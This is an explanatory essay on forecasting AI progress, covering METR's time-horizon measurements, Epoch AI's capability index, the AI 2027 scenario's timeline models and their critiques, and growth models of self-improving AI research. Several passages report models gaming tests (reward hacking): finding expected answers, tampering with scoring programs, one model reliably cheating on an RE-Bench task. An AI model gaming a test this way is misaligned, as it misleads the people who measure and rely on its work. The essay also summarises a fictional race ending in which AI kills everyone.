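METR published the latest update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from The Information: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is much faster than the original estimate of seven months, but slower than the 89 days METR calculated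 in January for the period since 2024. The figures support a faster trend in recent years than in 2019–2023, but they don't show that it is still accelerating.

Progress has also been faster than the original trend. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about 10 hours, or about a quarter of a working week, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

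### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so the horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from a week of work to a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that will take about 20 months from November 2026, reaching a year in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will take about 39 months, reaching a year in early 2030.

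*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend in the same way to estimate when AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person a day, a week, a month and a year. It describes these dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Its error bands cover only the variation between models, not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

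The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Later doublings may take longer if growth in computing power slows, as Ord expects, or less time if AI speeds up its own research. The calculation also assumes that succeeding half the time is enough. If the forecaster wants 80% success and the 80% horizon is still a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching the target takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds 8 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is 20 hours rather than 40, the date moves later by one doubling.

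A bigger assumption is that a year-long task is simply a longer version of a week-long one. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as when fixing one fault in a complex system reveals the next. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Few people do a year of interdependent work alone from a fixed set of instructions. They usually get new information and new colleagues along the way, and often a new goal. METR also could not easily check whether the trend holds at that length, because timing one person on one 2,000-hour task would take nearly as many hours as all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined.

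Even so, caution has not always made these extrapolations more accurate. Kwa and colleagues' "naive" extrapolation predicted that the horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two doublings, which would now take until mid-2027 at the fast rate and early 2028 at the slow one. Both dates are earlier than their range.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

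To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. METR acknowledged in its February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

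As a result, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether that model's jump above the trend was real acceleration or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein agreed about the uncertainty: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

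METR included longer tasks in its November update to address this problem. They should make an estimate of 40 hours more meaningful than it would have been in May. Measuring how long such tasks take people will still be hard, because each human attempt takes a week or more and many fail.

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, causes a different kind of error. A model may get a good score without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, then several human reviewers check them and correct the scores. No correction is obviously right, because counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure ignores that the model might have completed the task honestly if it had tried.

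METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated a horizon between 11 hours and over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. The top of the range is about 25 times the bottom, which equals almost a year and a half of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, presents the objection that the usefulness of a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours depends on whether someone checks its output. On this view, the model is transformative for a researcher who checks every result and keeps only the good ones. It is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, because unsupervised commercial use requires success rates of 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field.

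If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the logistic curve puts the 95% horizon at about a thirtieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 95% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. One simple explanation would be that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task. But the 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be even shorter.

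METR replies that it can't measure very high success rates well. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects the trend to be similar at any success rate, because the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the 2025 data (every 204 and 207 days, respectively). This may no longer hold. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction, put its 80% horizon at just over an hour, about 14 times shorter than its 50% horizon. One noisy measurement doesn't establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, AI will do reliable work later than the 50% trend implies.

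People don't always succeed at these tasks either. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. A 50% success rate is most useful when a company can run an agent several times and keep the best result, and forecasts of automated AI research mostly concern that situation. Repeated runs help only if the company can tell which result is best and the agent succeeds at least sometimes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with the last group.

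### Tidy tests and messy jobs

Some people at METR have cautioned against reading too much into the graph. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, as telling MIT Technology Review that people did this in "a bunch of ways". METR said when it announced the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

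Steve Newman developed this into an objection in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The test tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and hardly any involve working with other people. METR had rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The tests therefore left out the kind of task that matters most for automating research.

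Newman acknowledged that METR had already checked whether messiness affected its results. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But when they split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, models improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and that this result should have been the headline. That success rate shows how useful models were in early 2025, but how fast they were improving, which METR's comparison measured, matters more for a forecast. However, even the messier half contained no really messy work, so the comparison can't settle what happens on such work.

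Newman also suspected that the rate of improvement would vary between kinds of work, just as prices have fallen faster for solar panels than for wind turbines. METR's later study of other fields found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Newman's conclusion that the graph was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts looks weaker now, because it relied on a doubling time of seven months.

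METR's professionals also started each task without knowing the project, as new hires would. When Kwa and colleagues tested how much this mattered on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The models did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' shorter times would suggest. If the same ratio held for long tasks, a task that METR rates at one working week would take an experienced insider roughly two to eight hours.

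Results from real work support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam argues that the gap between real tasks and the benchmark is growing. If he is right, METR's best defence of its trend fails, because it depends on the error being constant. Forecasts based on the benchmark would then be further off each year.

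### Tasks that require judgement

METR's November update included some of the work that its earlier tests had left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report, describes two such tasks. In one, models did METR's own work of designing new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

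Both tasks are closer to research taste than to programming. Researchers can't quickly test whether they chose a good direction, which also makes research taste hard to train with reinforcement learning. These results are therefore directly relevant to whether progress in coding will carry over to the rest of AI research.

The models are getting better at this work, but accounts of how good they are now differ. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Perhaps a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use. Either way, going from clearly below to borderline in a year is a real improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal ratings.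 Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two kinds of task, scored by small groups of people, are too little evidence to establish how far models' judgement lags behind their coding. But they do show that a model with a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks can still do poor work on tasks that a research organisation needs done every month.

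### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's measure of progress does without human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. A simple average would not work, because nobody runs every model on every test, and the old tests have become too easy. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses these numbers so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

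expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but here a test's difficulty comes from how well models do on it. A new, harder benchmark can therefore join the index without timing people on it, provided that some models have taken both the old and new tests. The disadvantage is that an ECI score, such as 150, doesn't correspond to any number of working hours or level of human skill.

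GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The pace has been fairly steady since then. The speedup came at about the time developers began training models to reason at length, so better post-training is a likely cause.

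The acceleration may not extend to all abilities. Epoch AI found a similar speedup on three metrics, but all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. That test has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change.

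A straight line on the index means that the best model gains the same number of points each year. This shows that AI is improving at a constant rate only if every point is an equal amount of improvement, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI justifies this assumption. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise from 125 to 130 on a capability index is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 165. In Epoch AI's formula, equal gains in points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but they may not add equally to what a model can do in a job. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a model that scores 167 is not 11% better than one that scores 150.

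The same doubt applies to METR's graph. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled about six times while the ECI rose 24 points, or about four points per doubling. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it doubled about three and a half times while the ECI rose 17 points, or about five points per doubling. For the same models, progress looks exponential in hours and roughly linear in points, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the choice of unit. Neither scale marks the level at which a model could do an AI researcher's job, so a forecaster who wants a date has to estimate that level separately.

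## The AI 2027 scenario and its forecasting model

*AI 2027* tries to estimate how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace an AI company's programmers, a threshold that METR's graph does not show. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

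Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but the agents often bungle their tasks. A fictional company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, builds the world's largest data centers and trains a model with 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which greatly speeds up its research. In October the story splits into two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of the year, and AI eventually kills everyone.

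Everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on the superhuman coder. In a supplement on timelines, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast its arrival using two methods, "time-horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps".

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Time-horizon extension is the simpler method. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% time horizon METR estimated at 15 minutes in March 2025, and continues the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder.

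Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a time horizon AI would need. Lifland thought that AI able to do six months of real programming work fairly consistently could automate large projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people it timed were not the best in their field, so a horizon measured on those tasks overstates AI's ability. To allow for this, he set the target at 10 years of working time, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. He pointed out that the professionals METR timed had a horizon of about 90 minutes on the same tasks, so AI might outperform people at much of their work long before its horizon reached years.

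Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. They added about four months for making the AI as cheap and fast as the definition requires, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. A computer then repeated the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random from their ranges, to produce a distribution of arrival dates.

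### Doublings that take less and less time

The dates depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (*superexponential* growth), and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is

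4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings approaches 45 months, ten times the first interval. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028 if the count starts in March 2025.

The next table applies both rules to the forecasters' targets. It leaves out the adjustments for cost, speed and internal models, and any help AI gives to research.

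| Time horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | – | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's required time horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates more than two years apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second case, reaching a horizon of 1,200 years takes only four months longer than reaching one of 10 years. The superexponential assumption therefore brings the date forward and makes it depend little on the required horizon, which is one of the least certain inputs. The AI Futures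 Project later calculated that, in the complete model with Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028 with constant doubling times and in January 2027 with shrinking ones.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for assuming that the length of tasks AI can do would double faster and faster. METR's trend had been faster since 2024 than before, though they acknowledged that this rested on few data points. They also thought that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month ones than from one-day projects to two-day ones. They were unsure whether this holds for AI, which had relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

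### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which tries to list what AI would still lack after mastering RE-Bench, a good test of research engineering. RE-Bench is a set of tasks from METR, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

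The median person scored 0.12 on RE-Bench after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI score was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it made many attempts and only the best was kept. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. Jurkovic's own 80% range for that date was August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's extended to January 2031.

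They expected an AI system at that point to complete some several-hour tasks with little help but to need close supervision on many others. They then estimated how many months each remaining improvement would take at the 2024 rate of AI progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed independent estimates.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks instead of tasks of a few hours | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
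| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians, in months** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

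The biggest disagreement is over work without tests to check it. Jurkovic found that on METR's messier tasks over an hour long, the best models' performance lagged about seven months behind their performance on tidier ones. Lifland expected the skills from long, checkable projects to carry over to vaguer ones, but noted that AI's progress on benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him more than its effects on real work. FutureSearch's forecasters observed that AI agents had run RE-Bench's scoring program about ten times as often as human experts did. They expected AI to stop doing this, but work without a score would also require it to keep track of dozens of colleagues' changing, unwritten preferences.

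These estimates are mostly judgement. Lifland's six-month estimate has an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months, and he reached it by multiplying several guesses together. Listing the gaps is still useful because a reader who disagrees can say which estimate is too low.

### Research that speeds itself up

Both methods assume that AI will speed up its own development by helping with research. Lifland estimated that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as without AI, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. They attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and assumed that AI would not speed up the growth in compute. Using Lifland's estimate, overall progress with a superhuman coder would be (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75 times as fast as without AI.

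The speedup starts at a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and grows as AI approaches a superhuman coder, so a large part of the remaining work goes faster. Without the speedup, Lifland's median from the benchmarks-and-gaps method would have been four years later.

The final forecasts also account for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The table shows each median year for the superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

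| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's final median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was later than the median from either of his models, because he thought that anything they left out was more likely to delay it than to hasten it. In May 2025 he revised both models after criticism from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon extension model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps model. The most important correction was for diminishing returns, since each improvement in AI software takes more research than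 the last.

### A physicist examines the code

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. He read the code as well as the supplement, and Lifland checked his draft for factual errors.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. The date at which it becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction, and the starting horizon does not enter into it. A forecaster could start from a nanosecond and require a trillion years, and the curve would still reach the target before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, because many of the simulated futures have constant doubling times, but the single most likely date was still mid-2026. The forecasters had also fixed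 the reduction at exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

He found the arguments for the curve weak. He wrote that an amateur can do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. If he is right, each doubling of project length could be harder for AI than the last, rather than easier.

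The model also fitted the past badly. titotal extended the model's formula for the research speedup back to 2022 and got a value of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Jurkovic, however, had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% in 2022–2024. With this formula included, the superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier measurements. Even the "exponential" case was superexponential, because the research speedup bent the curve upwards.

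titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched the data almost equally well. One was superexponential, as the forecasters had assumed, and its time horizon reached infinity by 2030. The other accelerated more gently and reached a time horizon of only a few months by then. He argued that with so few data points, the choice of curve largely determines the forecast.

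He was harsher about the use of RE-Bench. The forecasters had assumed a maximum score of 2.0 before fitting their curve. When he let the data determine the maximum, the curve levelled off almost immediately, which he also found implausible. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement rather than any result from the curve.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered within hours. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in late 2025. They rejected most of the criticism but paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

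The most serious mistake was in the research speedup at the halfway point to a superhuman coder. The code used the geometric mean of the starting and final values, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives about 1.9. The fix moved the median forecast of the time-horizon-extension method nine months later and removed the impossible values for past years. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's earlier data much better. The group attributed this largely to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

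Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for that method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which the group emphasised is still a serious possibility.

The forecasters largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose and blamed it on a lack of time. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s predicted time horizons, after titotal showed that it did not come from the model. In December 2025 they updated the supplement with a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

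The forecasters kept the superexponential assumption, and Lifland now thought he should have given it a probability above 45%. His main argument is that an AI system much better than people at all programming would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. On the starting horizon, he replied that the doubling time depends on a system's level of ability, not on the date. A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. Under the 10% rule, its first doubling would take about 16 years.

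This answers the puzzle about nanoseconds, but it doesn't show that doubling times were already shrinking at a horizon of 15 minutes, where the 2025 model has the shrinking begin. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and 10% less time than the last after that, Lifland's target of 10 years takes about 60 months to reach, compared with 37 if the shrinking begins at 15 minutes. The size of the reduction matters about as much. If doubling times shrink from 15 minutes onward, reaching the target takes 28 months with a reduction of 15% per doubling and 51 months with one of 5%.

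METR's measurements since then support the pace that Lifland and Jurkovic expected, but don't show that it is still increasing. Under the 10% rule, the horizon would have doubled five or six times between March 2025 and November 2026, with each doubling taking 3.6 months on average. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon is also about 3.6 months. But a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would produce the same number of doublings over that period.

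titotal objected above all to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model. He advised plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with that advice, but argued that nobody can avoid a forecast altogether. A student who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that it is far away.

### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It still uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. The April 2025 methods had counted only labor as a source of better software, while the new model also includes the computing power used for experiments. It keeps the superexponential assumption, with each doubling of the time horizon typically needing 8% less additional effective compute than the last, measured in orders of magnitude.

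The model follows AI research through three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, ending with the automated coder. Research speeds up, but each experiment still needs computing power, so faster coding helps less and less.
2. AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the best human researcher. This makes better use of the same computing power.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself, which may lead to superintelligence.

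With Lifland's median inputs and shrinking doubling times, the new model moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated research speedup before full automation, partly because the model corrected the interpolation mistake and accounted for diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added another. Updated estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added the last year. Slower growth in measured 80% time horizons than Lifland had expected accounted for only about 0.6 years of the total. The later date therefore mainly reflects corrections to the forecasters' reasoning, and is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

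Both forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgement. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered errors and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of events "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He admitted that the model clashed with his intuition that the events of *AI 2027* would happen in the same order but take a year or two longer.

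Kokotajlo also tested the superexponential assumption by replacing it with a constant doubling time. With his other inputs unchanged, this delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. The assumption matters less when the trend is already fast. When he combined a constant doubling time with the faster recent trend, in which the horizon doubles about every four months, the automated coder arrived in 2030.

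The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror misread the new forecasts. They compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, they also presented a date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it was calculated from Lifland's inputs. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the site.

### Later, then earlier again

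| Revision | Direction | Forecasts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Later | Superhuman coder, Lifland's model medians: August 2027 to February 2029, and December 2028 to March 2030 | Diminishing returns to research |
| December 2025 | Later | AGI, since April 2025: Kokotajlo from 2028 to December 2030, Lifland from 2031 to January 2035 | New model, with less help from AI before it automates coding |
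| April 2026 | Earlier | Most of a two-and-a-half-year reduction in Lifland's median for the automated coder | Time horizons doubling every 4 to 4.5 months |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Evidence from coding uplift and revenue added |

The rows give dates for different milestones, so they can't be read as one series. Lifland's mid-2032 figure was evidently for the automated coder, since his median for AGI was January 2035. By August 2026 his median for the automated coder had moved two and a half years earlier, to January 2030. The August change was small, so most of that shift must have happened in April.

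In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow within a year or two. He attributed the fast trend since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could not keep expanding at the same rate once it used most of their training compute. He said he would expect AGI sooner if the trend continued. In April, the group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and moved its forecasts earlier.

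In the August update, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, but the evidence behind the forecast changed more than the dates. Until then, the model had used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo had been uneasy about this for months. Nobody knew whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years, and he feared that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027 because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to time.

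The new anchors are AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times more productive programmers are with AI than without it. Kokotajlo had called uplift a much better trend to extend. A forecaster could estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive, which is closer to automating coding than any length of test task is. But in December he lacked a series of good studies showing how fast uplift was growing.

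Revenue is easier to measure but harder to connect to a milestone, because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. The group's December calculation started from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, more than half of the world's output, around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

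## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

The last stage of the AI Futures Model, in which AI does all the research and improves itself, rests on an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this. The economist Charles Jones modelled in 1995 how research effort turns into new technology, and in 2017 Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out when automating research would make growth explosive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and disputes Good's claim that an explosion is certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of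 something that better AI can't supply.

In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some writers apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. They instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed.

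### The growth equation

Let A stand for software quality, measured by how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R stand for research effort. Jones's model, applied to AI, is then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return on extra effort. It is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't divide every problem into parts. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. If β is above zero and the team of human researchers stays the same size, growth slows.

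AI researchers change this, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If AI supplies all the effort, and R grows in proportion to A, then A can replace R in the equation:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

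Suppose β is 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. At r = 0.8, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the next takes about 15% more time. If the first doubling takes a year, the sixth takes six months in the first case and two years in the second. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, as they did under *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve. Software can't improve infinitely, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also estimate how far it is from its effective limits.

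The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ is at most 1. If r is 1.2, β is then at most 0.83, and each doubling takes at most 11% less time than the last.

Even with r below 1, automation could bring a great deal of progress before it slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.5 (an invented figure), software would at first improve 32 times as fast. At r = 0.8, that pace would halve after eight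 doublings. Software now improves roughly threefold a year, so those eight doublings would take under three months instead of five years. This example assumes that AI researchers need only the chips they run on.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, growing effort just offsets growing difficulty. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They use Ho and colleagues' figure of threefold annual progress in algorithms and assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

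Small changes in these inputs can move r across the threshold. The table holds growth in effort at threefold and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The highest is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
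| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | Threefold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), all of training | Tenfold | 2.1 |

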